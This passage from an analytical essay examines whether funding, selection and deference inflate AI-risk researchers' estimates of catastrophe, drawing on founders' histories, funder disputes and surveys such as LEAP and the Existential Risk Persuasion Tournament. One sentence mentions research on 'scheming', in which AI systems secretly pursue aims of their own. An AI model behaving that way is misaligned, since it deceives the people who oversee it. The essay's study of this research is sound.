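Belonging mattered too. In a LessWrong discussion of Legg's answers in 2011, one reader complained that people believed a superintelligence would recycle humans for their atoms mostly because this was "the party line around here". The reader also suspected that the Singularity Institute found the belief convenient, since milder scenarios would weaken its appeal to donors. Another replied that the institute had only a handful of researchers, whose views varied widely. So critics were already saying that money influenced the institute's views four years before the large grants, when it had very little money.

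Outside this circle, the subject brought less prestige. Legg expected serious study of the risk to "remain fringe" until people believed that human-level AI might come in their lifetimes. CSER's *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future* describes an early change in the subject's standing, before the large grants, when a philosopher, a scientist and a software engineer proposed a Cambridge centre to study extinction-level risks. By 2014 a researcher could gain academic standing from the topic without a large grant.

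### What happened to the founders' beliefs

Early texts can't settle whether motivated reasoning sustains researchers' beliefs about AI risk, but Yudkowsky's account of his years as an optimist is useful evidence about how it could. By his own description, Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, spent six years defending a plan to build superintelligence quickly without updating on the objections to it, partly because dropping the plan would have lost him status. He eventually abandoned the belief behind it, even though his friends and donors shared that belief. Critics and defenders can both cite this episode, but it doesn't show whether he would notice if the same thing were happening now.

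Bostrom comes closer to a direct test because he lost his institute. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024, and he left the university. As founder of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, he still discusses the risks of AI in Thought Economics' *Making AI Safe*. But he kept his reputation, which rests largely on his work on superintelligence, and in Chen and Gesche's experiment a bonus continued to have an effect after it ended. His case therefore counts against little more than the idea that the Oxford post alone kept him worried.

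Legg's income now comes from a company that builds AI. He still raises the dangers with job applicants, and TIME reported in 2023 that conversations with him had made DeepMind's chief operating officer worry about her children's future. Grants for safety research can't easily explain this, because he doesn't need them, though an AI company might still benefit from executives who sound responsible.

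Testing the inflation claim requires estimates from before and after the large grants, and the founders left very few. Good and Yudkowsky gave no early probability of catastrophe in these texts, and Bostrom's covered all causes. Legg did give one for AI, but it ranged from 5% to 50%, a factor of 19 in odds. The bias in the earlier examples multiplied the odds by about 1.7, which would be too small to detect in a range that wide. The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book still used Legg's 2011 answer when it collected such estimates for *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, which suggests that he hasn't published a more precise one.

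Yudkowsky has clearly become more pessimistic. In 2008 he still hoped to work out how to build a safe superintelligence. In April 2022 he wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the problem and should aim to die with more dignity, and his 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The timing of the money doesn't reveal much about why he changed, since MIRI's best year for donations came before the 2022 post and his large pay rise came after it. Bostrom seems to have changed his views less. He has said in recent years that it would be tragic if fear stopped people from ever developing advanced AI, which is close to what he wrote in 2002.

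Even a clear rise in someone's estimate wouldn't show that money had caused it, because AI improved enormously over the same years. In 2011 Peter Bentley, another of Kruel's respondents, wished that researchers were on track to build something as clever as a frog. Suppose a founder said 20% in 2014 and says 60% now. The odds have risen from 1:4 to 3:2, a factor of 6. We can observe only this total, not how much of it the new evidence justifies. If a fair reading of that evidence would also multiply the odds by 6, the estimate isn't inflated. If it would multiply them by only 3.5, incentives or some other bias supplied the remaining factor of about 1.7.

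The wording of an estimate helps a little in judging whether it has been inflated. The probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is the probability that someone builds a sufficiently powerful AI by then, multiplied by the probability that it causes a catastrophe if they do. If progress raises the first from 50% to 95% and the second stays at 20%, the overall estimate rises from 10% to 19%, even though the person's view of how dangerous such an AI would be hasn't changed. A conditional estimate like Yudkowsky's, which already assumes that someone will build the AI, shouldn't rise for this reason, but it could rise because faster progress leaves less time for safety research, or because companies turn out to be less careful than he had hoped. A critic who suspects inflation should therefore look at conditional estimates first and ask what new evidence the person gives for the change.

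A better test would compare the founders with people who saw the same evidence but gained nothing from alarm. Good became more worried in retirement, which shows that this can happen without being paid for it, but he is only one person.

### Early thinkers who are not called founders

The people we now call founders took up the idea early and kept believing it, partly because we reserve the word for people who did. Some of Michie's computer scientists thought the risk of a machine takeover substantial or overwhelming in the 1970s, but nobody calls them founders, and we don't know whether they kept worrying. David Plaisted, a computer science professor, told Kruel that he had long wondered about such questions and was surprised that people weren't more concerned. But the problems of AI looked so difficult that he wasn't worried.

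Others stayed interested but disagreed. The economist Robin Hanson had thought for years about whether an AI could rapidly improve its own capabilities, and he wasn't convinced. He debated the question with Yudkowsky online in late 2008, and a book of their exchanges also includes a live debate from 2011 and later essays. Ben Goertzel, a former director of research at the Singularity Institute, published an essay in 2010 explaining why he rejected what he called the institute's "Scary Idea". People remember both men as critics, but they knew the early arguments as well as almost anyone.

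A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Twenty people each put the risk at 20% in 2005. Over the next ten years, ten of them raise their estimate to 35% and the other ten lower theirs to 5%, so the average is still 20%. But the second ten are now below the 10% at which the problem seems worth a career, so they leave to do something else. A historian looking for the founders in 2015 finds only the ten who stayed. All of them have held the belief for a decade, and their average estimate has risen from 20% to 35%.

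The historian could wrongly take the ten as proof that the belief survives honest scrutiny, when half of those who scrutinised it gave it up. The historian could also wrongly blame money for the rise, when nobody in the example was paid. To avoid both mistakes, a researcher would have to choose the group before knowing how their views turned out. Kruel's interviewees would be a good start, since their names and many of their answers are on record, and a researcher could ask them again.

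## What founders' views can show about people who joined after 2015

Most people who now work on AI risk started after 2015, so the charge of motivated reasoning is mainly about them. Defenders often answer that the founders believed in the danger before the large grants arrived, so incentives can't be why newcomers believe in it now.

Conclusions about how the founders formed their views apply to people who joined after 2015 only if the newcomers reached their estimates in the same way. Some people learned Mandarin for love of the language when there was little business to do in China. We can't infer from their motives why students enrolled in Mandarin courses in 2010, when speaking it could get them a job.

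The founders show that people can reach a high estimate of the risk without large funding, but not how many later entrants did so. Suppose the arguments alone bring 10 people a year into the field. The arguments would explain most entrants if the field takes on 12 people a year but only 5% if it takes on 200, and the founders' history would be the same in both cases.

The field's growth doesn't show why newer researchers joined, either. In December 2025 the journalist Celia Ford reported in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that applications to MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, had risen about twentyfold in three years. Grants and salaries were plentiful then, but AI was also improving quickly, and either could have attracted the applicants.

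### Five routes to a high estimate

A group of newcomers could come to have high estimates in at least five ways, and most real people probably combine several of them.

| Route | What happens | What the founders' early views contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the arguments | The newcomer works through the case for catastrophic risk and finds it convincing | The arguments, which are equally good whoever wrote them |
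| New evidence | The newcomer raises their estimate because of what AI systems have since done | Predictions to compare with the evidence, where they were precise enough |
| Deference | The newcomer adopts the founders' estimate because the founders seem to know | The estimate itself, including any mistakes in it |
| Selection into the field | The newcomer joins because their estimate is already high | A field to join, but no evidence that the estimate is right |
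| Incentives after entry | The newcomer's estimate rises once they have pay, friends and standing to lose | No protection, because the founders' unpaid years were not the newcomer's |

Newcomers who have checked the arguments themselves need the founders' example least, but it matters when they checked. According to Transformer, many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, with drawing them into the field. Someone who read them at school and accepted the argument, then took a job in 2019, had no more money at stake while reading than the founders did. But someone who first met the argument in the opening week of a paid fellowship is more like the advisers who learned of their commission before they saw the evidence.

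It is hard to tell whether people changed their views because of new evidence or because they deferred to others. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped start effective altruism, describes the "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017" in a reply to Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero had alarmed people, and around the same time a couple of leading safety researchers began arguing that human-level AI might be only five years away. People who changed their forecasts that year may not know whether the programs or the researchers persuaded them.

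The community also produces and interprets much of the evidence. Transformer quotes a 2025 paper that compares studies of "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue aims of their own, with research from fifty years ago on whether apes could learn language. According to the paper, a small set of overlapping authors wrote most of the scheming studies, and such "concerned researchers may be naturally prone to over-interpret" what they see. If that is right, a newcomer who reads ten of these studies has less than ten studies' worth of independent evidence. The founders' early beliefs can't show whether it is right, because they came before any of the experiments.

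### Why a hundred followers add little to five founders

Deferring to other people is often sensible, since nobody has time to check everything, but it is a mistake to count people who defer as if each had studied the question independently. If five founders study the risk and a hundred newcomers copy their average, a survey of all 105 only shows what the five founders think.

Most newcomers do some thinking of their own, but this may help less than one would expect. Suppose the founders' errors are independent and typically of the same size, with variance σ². Each newcomer also reads the arguments and makes an independent error of that size, but then gives 90% of the weight to the founders' average and only 10% to their own reading. In the average of all 105 estimates, the founders' view has a weight of 95/105 and the newcomers' own readings share the other 10/105. The variance of the error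 is then

(95/105)² × σ²/5 + (10/105)² × σ²/100 ≈ 0.164σ².

The average of n independent estimates has a variance of σ²/n, so the 105 estimates are about as informative as six independent ones. Even if the newcomers gave their own reading half the weight, the 105 estimates would be less informative than 18 independent ones.

Deference can also build up one person at a time, in what economists call an information cascade. In a simple example, people decide in turn whether AI is dangerous. Each has a private impression that is right two times out of three, and can see what earlier people concluded but not why. If the first two both say "dangerous", the third should say so too, even if their own impression is reassuring, because two impressions outweigh one. The fourth person and everyone after them are in the same position.

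The first two people are both wrong with probability 1/9 and both right with probability 4/9. If they disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next two people start afresh. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer one time in five, no matter how many people join. If a hundred people had each reported their private impression instead, the majority would have been wrong less than one time in a thousand. A cascade can just as easily convince a profession that a real danger is imaginary. This may have happened among academics who dismissed AI risk because their colleagues did.

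Nobody in this example is paid or careless. Real newcomers are better off than these people because they can read the founders' reasons as well as their conclusions, and a probability carries more information than a yes or a no. But this only helps if they use the reasons to form their own view.

One precaution is to ask people for their views before they hear anyone else's. In another reply to Yudkowsky, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord describes an exercise from 2017 in which well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute each drew a curve showing when they expected human-level AI, without seeing the others' curves. The eight median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, but five fell between 2032 and 2035. Those five people may have agreed because of the evidence, or they may have influenced one another over years of conversation.

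Another precaution is for people to give two estimates, one based on their own reading of the arguments and one that also takes account of what others think. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, does something like this in *lukeprog's quick takes*. Since 2010, his own view has been that if anyone builds superintelligence under roughly current conditions, everyone will probably die or lose nearly all their power. His overall view partly defers to others, which makes it "more agnostic" and less alarming. An outsider trying to count independent judgments would need the first kind of estimate.

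People who defer also inherit any bias in the estimates they copy. Ruth, the invented researcher, has raised her estimate from a fair 20% to 30% because of her pay and standing, and she might persuade an unpaid volunteer to say 30% as well. The volunteer has no incentive to remove, so by our definition the inflation claim is false of the volunteer, even though Ruth's incentives raised the number. A volunteer who copied the 20% Ruth gave in 2006 would not have inherited this bias. Defenders who point to the founders' unpaid years should therefore ask whether newcomers are deferring to the founders' views from those years or to their current statements.

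### How selection raises the average

A field's average estimate of a risk can be far above the public's even if joining the field never changes anyone's mind. Suppose 10,000 people have heard of AI risk, and the higher someone's estimate of it, the more likely they are to take up the work.

| Estimate | People | Share who join | Number who join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7,000 | 0.1% | 7 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
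| 40% | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |

The 10,000 people's estimates average 7.4%, and those of the 127 who join average (7 × 2% + 20 × 10% + 100 × 40%) / 127, or about 33%. None of them has changed their beliefs, so the origin, maintenance and inflation claims are false of every one of them.

Now suppose that pay, friendship and status multiply the odds each entrant gives by 1.5. Those who said 2% now say 3%, those who said 10% say about 14%, and those who said 40% say 50%. The average rises to about 42%. Selection accounts for about 26 of the 34 points between the public's average and the field's, and incentives account for about 9 (figures are rounded).

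Going from 7.4% to 42% multiplies the odds by about 9, while the incentives in the example multiplied them by 1.5. A critic who blamed the whole gap on incentives would therefore greatly overstate their effect. But selection doesn't explain the whole gap either, because incentives did inflate the estimates of the hundred people who went from 40% to 50%.

The two effects also interact, because incentives raise the average more when selection has filled the field with people whose estimates are near the middle of the scale. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 adds ten points to an estimate of 40% but only one point to an estimate of 2%. If the same incentives had acted on all 10,000 people, the average would have risen only from 7.4% to 9.9%.

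Selection barely changes the group left behind. The 9,873 people who don't join average 7.1%, and they include 900 of the 1,000 people at 40%. Selection would have a larger effect on a small group, such as professional forecasters with an interest in AI. If the most worried forecasters leave to work on safety, the ones who remain will look less worried than forecasters as a whole.

A single survey can't separate selection from incentives, because both produce a field of worried people. Researchers would have to ask people for their estimates of AI risk before they apply for their first post and again a few years later. It would also help to follow the applicants that programmes like MATS reject. If accepted and rejected applicants began with similar estimates and saw the same news about AI, but only the accepted ones became more worried, something about being in the field probably caused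 the change, though it might be what they learned there rather than what they were paid.

### Who makes which arguments

In *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism*, Linchuan Zhang (2021) applied this kind of reasoning to the movement that funds much of the work on AI risk. Zhang, who worked for one of the movement's research organisations, cited a friend in the cryptocurrency business who had remarked that nearly all the new start-ups made sense only if the price of bitcoin rose more than fivefold. People who work at these start-ups will therefore be unusually optimistic about bitcoin, even if each reached that view fairly.

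Zhang adds that selection also happens when people decide whether to speak. If a hundred clever people have unbiased but varied opinions about cryptocurrency, an outsider will mostly hear from the believers, plus a few curmudgeons who have their own biases. Something similar may happen with AI risk, because a person who looks into it for a month and puts the risk at 1% will probably go back to their old job without writing anything.

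Motivated reasoning can then add to the effect of selection. Zhang quotes a consultant who had assessed the cost-effectiveness of a medical device for the company developing it. About a decade after the work ended, the consultant reread the paper and found that nearly every choice slightly favoured the device. Peer reviewers had not noticed, because each choice was reasonable by itself. A catastrophe estimate built in steps could go wrong in the same way. If a researcher multiplies six probabilities to get 5%, raising each by a tenth gives 5% × 1.1⁶, or almost 9%.

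Zhang proposed a test for motivated reasoning. Honest mistakes should fall in both directions, so if outside reviewers keep finding errors that favour an organisation's preferred conclusion, motivated reasoning is a likely cause. But Zhang later pointed out that selection can produce the same pattern without motivated reasoning. An organisation that assesses twenty projects and picks the two that look best will tend to pick ones it has overrated. By the same logic, people who compare twenty possible disasters and work on the one that looks worst will probably have overestimated it somewhat, even if they had no wish to. Zhang thought the theoretical part of the critique was stronger than the evidence, which was consistent with widespread motivated reasoning but didn't establish it.

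Inside AI companies, the pressure on what people publish may instead favor playing down risks. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Another former employee described a large review process in which policy, communications and legal teams commented mostly on appearances. If these accounts are typical, company researchers are more worried than their papers suggest.

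### Funders as a filter

A funder can change the average view in a field without changing anyone's mind, by choosing whom to support. In AI safety, a few donors have a lot of this power. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million into the area since January 2024, according to Transformer, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving.

Yudkowsky accuses Open Philanthropy of rewarding low estimates of AI risk, though critics of the field usually assume that such donors reward alarm. He argues that before ChatGPT's release in 2022, the people who controlled its money thought human-level AI was probably about thirty years away and put the chance of ruin below 10%. He cites a report by Joe Carlsmith, which multiplied the probabilities of several steps to reach about 5%, a method Yudkowsky thinks makes almost any disaster look unlikely. He says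 staff told him views like these would decide whether his institute got a grant. He also calls the funder's beliefs "ultimately self-serving", because they suited its donors and friends. One of the field's founders is therefore alleging motivated reasoning himself, but about estimates he considers too low.

The replies to Yudkowsky dispute parts of this. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an effective altruist who had read the reports when they came out, saw them as honest attempts to set out reasoning publicly for others to criticise. He granted that it was somewhat confusing for them to come from a big funder. MacAskill recalled that people close to Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the estimate in its published report. Another participant objected that nobody could yet call the estimates bad, since neither human-level AI nor the catastrophe had happened.

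If Yudkowsky is right, the effect on the field's average estimate could be large. If a funder supported all 27 entrants in the earlier example who put the risk at 10% or less, but only a quarter of the hundred who put it at 40%, the average among the 52 people with grants would be about 23%, compared with 33% among everyone who wanted to join. Both accusations could still be partly true, because a funder might favour people who are more worried than the public but less worried than Yudkowsky. The field's views would then come to resemble the funder's more than the founders'.

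A related dispute broke out in 2024 over whether the founders themselves could still get Open Philanthropy's support. Critics thought that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Hanson, among others, could no longer get grants for the work they considered most important. Others answered that many early researchers had moved to AI companies or governments and didn't need grants. The critics' complaint was mostly about reputation and politics. Their list doesn't suggest that Open Philanthropy chose people by how likely they thought catastrophe was, since it includes Hanson, a well-known sceptic.

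Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2024), responded to such complaints in November 2024 in *lukeprog's Quick takes*. He said that a refusal does not show the reason for it, and that the organisation had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental points, including whether AI poses a global catastrophic risk at all. In a reply, Oliver Habryka suspected that publicly criticising Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of the money, could still lose someone a grant. A staff shortage may explain many refusals, since Peter Favaloro, who makes grants for technical safety research at Open Philanthropy, wrote that it had too few staff to make as many grants as it should.

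If the critics are even partly right, the argument from the founders is weaker in another way. The founders held an unpopular view in public for years and didn't much mind sounding strange. A funder that avoids controversy would tend to choose people who worry more about how they sound. These people may be more careful and accurate than the founders, but the founders' willingness to disagree with the people around them is poor evidence that the newcomers would do the same.

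### Do newcomers think for themselves?

Defenders can reply, with some evidence, that newcomers check the arguments. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which asked specialists how AI might go wrong and what to do about it, found more opposition to the standard views than its author had expected. People who simply copied the founders would not disagree with them so much. But newcomers could reject the founders' story about how a catastrophe would happen and still adopt their sense of how likely one is. A better sign of independence is that a researcher can say which step of the argument is weakest and how far their estimate would fall if that step failed.

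The field's habits both help and hinder this kind of checking. Researchers post their work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where the discussion is unusually detailed and fair-minded, according to Transformer. But many don't send papers to the conferences where sceptical academics would read them. When David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked why, a common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Researchers may miss the best objections to an argument if they check it only with people who joined the field because they believed it.

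Defenders also say, correctly, that every field selects for belief. A commenter on *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares surveys of AI company researchers who work on AI's long-term future with surveys of philosophers of religion. Most philosophers of religion believe in God, but citing them as evidence that most philosophers do would be misleading. The comparison doesn't show that the specialists are wrong, since they also know the arguments best.

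In our example, the 1,000 people at 40% might have reached that estimate by studying AI more carefully than the others. Selection would then have filled the field with the best-informed people, and their 33% would deserve more trust than the public's 7.4%. Or they might just be gloomier by temperament, and then the 33% would deserve no more trust than the public's figure. We can't tell from the founders' history which is true of people who joined ten or twenty years later. Study alone doesn't seem to produce agreement, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that prominent AI researchers' estimates of the risk range from Roman Yampolskiy's 99% to Yann LeCun's effectively zero.

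Selection also biases the evidence more in some fields than in others. People who become cancer researchers probably think cancer is a more important problem than most people do, but we can establish that cancer kills without surveying them. People cite AI risk researchers' average estimate as evidence of the danger, and that average depends heavily on who chose to join the field.

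## What surveys and forecasts show about later entrants

Since 2015, researchers have surveyed thousands of people about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. None of the studies below reports what its participants believed before they began working on AI risk, so none can show directly whether the work changed their minds. But the studies can show whether people with different jobs and funders give different estimates.

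### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), partly funded by Open Philanthropy, surveys the same experts about once a month. In May and June 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert's estimates depended heavily on how fast AI improves.

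| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI can match or surpass the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The first three surveys in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) drew 339 computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers. About 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on the organisers' lists took part.

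The panel's organisers recorded more than most surveys do about what members have at stake, including their years of experience, whether they worked at a leading AI company, and whether they had ties to effective altruism. People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited but 28% of those who answered, while staff of leading AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who answered. Correcting for these differences in response did not meaningfully change the results, but the results were about AI's progress and use, not catastrophe.

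The institute could split its catastrophe estimates in the same way, but this wouldn't isolate the effect of money. It counts people as tied to effective altruism if they or their employers have received funding from the movement, if they endorse it, or if they work on AI safety. The group would therefore include both worried researchers with no grant and doubtful ones with large grants.

LEAP offers some evidence on whether experts exaggerate what AI can do. Murphy and colleagues found that in 2025 the median expert expected much slower progress than the heads of leading AI companies, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The experts weren't simply repeating the boldest claims, but this doesn't prove that their forecasts were fair, because company heads have their own reasons to talk up AI. The experts could also still overstate how dangerous a capable AI would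 be.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures from 272 specialists in AI risk. The specialists answered three times between September and November 2025, and saw one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. On average, they gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took new precautions. But catastrophic harm included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, as well as a million deaths, so this figure doesn't conflict with LEAP's.

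The researchers could track 826 invitations, and 163 of the recipients (20%) completed the survey. Other participants nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such volunteers may be more worried than experts in general. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to the field. This is a sensible way to find experts, but it excludes most newcomers, whose estimates would be the most useful baseline for measuring how the field changes its members' views.

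In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, conducted the largest survey of AI researchers, receiving answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. The wording of the questions varied between respondents. The question on extinction or severe disempowerment received 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

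The same paper describes putting a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event began, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%. The wording differed slightly and AI had improved in the meantime, but the paper also cites self-selection, since people chose to attend. Audience members aren't paid to attend, so salaries don't explain this group's very high estimates.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Defenders can say that the arguments persuade people who learn them, while critics can reply that the people who know the arguments best often make a living from them. People who were already worried may also have read more about safety.

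### Surveys of safety researchers

Studies of safety researchers are small. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 specialists, held between March 2023 and February 2024. They were chosen partly for seniority and variety of opinion, but all of them accepted to some degree that AI is an existential risk, and nobody from MIRI was available. The interviewer asked for their best guess at the probability of an existential catastrophe, and for their own view rather than other people's. This helps limit deference, but the standard questions didn't cover when people had joined the field, what they had believed before, or who paid them.

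When asked about their field's mistakes, some of the specialists mentioned insularity, too much reliance on theoretical argument and too little independent thought. People who only wanted to protect the field's reputation would probably have named other faults.

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. This is far above the 5% from AI researchers in general, but the outcome Bensinger asked about is also much broader than extinction.

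### People with different incentives

If pay largely determined catastrophe estimates, people who build AI should give lower estimates than people who live on safety grants. LEAP is the most systematic comparison, but it covers only forecasts about AI's progress. Murphy and colleagues found small differences among computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers, and these were rarely statistically significant.

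The available material on catastrophe is mostly statements by individuals. Three works collect some of them: *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

| Person | Position | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus Williams | Researcher at OpenAI | 70% | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
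| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, no date given |
| Evan Hubinger | Head of alignment at Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within ten years |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation |
| Yoshua Bengio | Academic | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" |
| Yann LeCun | AI pioneer | Below 0.01% | "Doom", loosely defined |

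Safety grants can't easily explain the first four estimates, because the people who gave them work or have worked for companies that build AI. A critic could answer that a company's safety staff also need a danger to work on, or that the company benefits from sounding responsible. The list is also biased toward high estimates, because an employee who says 70% is more likely to make headlines than one who says 1%.

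Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are the best-known late converts. Both had spent decades developing the methods behind today's AI before they began warning the public about it in 2023. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) says Hinton resigned from Google to speak freely and gives his estimate of the risk as 50%. Other lists give 10–20%, as does NDTV's *Does AI Pose An Existential Risk?* (2025). Luke Muehlhauser makes one estimate from his own reasoning and another that allows for colleagues' opinions, and anyone who does this could be quoted at either figure.

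Both men spoke out long after the large grants began, but they already had secure careers and didn't need the money. They also had a reason to resist the conclusion, since few people want to believe that their life's work may end in disaster. Their change of mind is therefore fairly good evidence that people can become alarmed without being paid to. Attention could still have been a reward, though, and neither man was a graduate who needed a first job.

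Counting converts can also mislead, because we notice people who change their minds more than people who don't. LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has seen much the same evidence without becoming alarmed. Three of the five experts in NDTV's article saw no existential risk either.

Agreement between people with opposite incentives is informative because opposite biases should make their estimates differ. Suppose a fair estimate is 20%, a career in safety multiplies the odds a person gives by 1.7, and a career building AI divides them by 1.7. The safety researchers would then say 30% and the builders 13%. If both groups say 20% instead, the biases are probably small, or something else is affecting both groups in the same way.

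Reading the same few authors is one thing that could do so. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) provides an extreme example. It asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. The models have no salary to bias their answers, but they learned from human writing that includes many of the estimates in this section, so their answers add little independent evidence.

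### The gap between experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. In a summary written with the institute, Hadshar gives the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 as 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years, the medians were 12% and about 2%. The participants argued for four months, with prizes for persuading others, but hardly anyone changed their mind.

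Participants in an EA Forum discussion, *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, debated whether money explained the difference. One saw a "giant financial and status incentive" for safety workers to exaggerate the danger, since their job security and standing depend on it. Another replied that anyone who wanted to be rich and famous could find a thousand better careers. A third accepted that motivated reasoning might play a part but thought the explanation too easy to apply to either side, because AI developers have just as clear a reason to play the danger down.

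The charge also holds only if the experts had such jobs. One participant in the discussion thought the tournament had recruited experts on AI in general, many of whom hadn't thought much about existential risk, though he later became less sure.

Others in the discussion suggested explanations that don't involve pay. Of the experts, 42% had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the two groups may have differed before the tournament began. The organisers had also shown everyone earlier estimates of AI risk, mostly around 5%, and the experts may have stayed closer to them. Wording can also greatly change people's estimates of such small probabilities. When the organisers asked the public about existential risk in a different way, the typical answer fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

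The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that tournament participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates for biological risks and the use of nuclear weapons. Pay alone explains this pattern poorly, because an AI researcher earns nothing from a greater risk of nuclear war. A gloomy temperament, or membership of a community that worries about all these dangers, would explain it better.

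In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest a kind of motivated reasoning that does not depend on pay. They argue that participants may have looked for evidence to confirm their views, and felt freer to do so on questions that would not be resolved soon. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also expected other people's long-run estimates to be higher than they were.

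People who fear AI mostly fear systems far more capable than those of 2022, so they had little reason to expect a disaster within a few years. It is therefore not a good sign of bias that their long-run forecasts were more extreme than their short-run ones. Superforecasters who dismissed the risk of extinction were as safe from embarrassment as the people who fear AI, because nobody would be left to correct them if extinction happened.

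The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes another attempt, in April and May 2023, with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about the risk. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The 11 concerned experts had been suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by others in effective altruism. The groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

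Incentives of the size assumed in earlier examples could explain only a little of this gap. The odds implied by 20% are about 200 times those implied by 0.12%. If careers in AI safety had multiplied the concerned group's odds by 1.7, removing that bias would lower their estimate only from 20% to about 13%. Unless incentives are much stronger than that, most of the gap must come from something else.

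The institute found several possible reasons why the sceptics and the concerned experts disagreed. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned experts started from the fact that many species died out after more intelligent ones arrived. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. Both groups could summarise the other's case well, so they weren't simply misunderstanding each other.

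Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The institute did not test whether funding influenced these dates, though a critic might say that the concerned group had a reason to prefer early ones because donors pay for dangers that are close. It also left open how much motivated reasoning contributed on either side.

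Six members of the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk. This is modest evidence against the claim that motivated reasoning sustains these beliefs, because people recruited for their alarm could still respond to good news.

The gap between superforecasters and experts also depends on how extreme the outcome is. In the 2026 LEAP survey, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%. Superforecasters aren't generally complacent about AI, and on this panel they weren't generally less alarmed than the experts.

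### Studies that could separate the claims

To test the origin claim, researchers have to start with people who have no opinion on AI risk. They could offer several hundred students a reading course on the subject and pay a randomly chosen half to complete it. If the paid half had more believers than the unpaid half a year later, the money would have caused some of those beliefs, even if only by getting more students to read the arguments.

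For the inflation claim, researchers could compare accepted and rejected applicants to a training programme, as the previous section suggested. This wouldn't take an enormous study. Suppose that over two years, news and chance typically move a person's odds up or down by a factor of about 2.7, which is 1 on a natural logarithmic scale. Being in the field multiplies them by a further 1.7, or 0.53 on that scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level of significance, each group would need about

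2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.53² ≈ 56 people.

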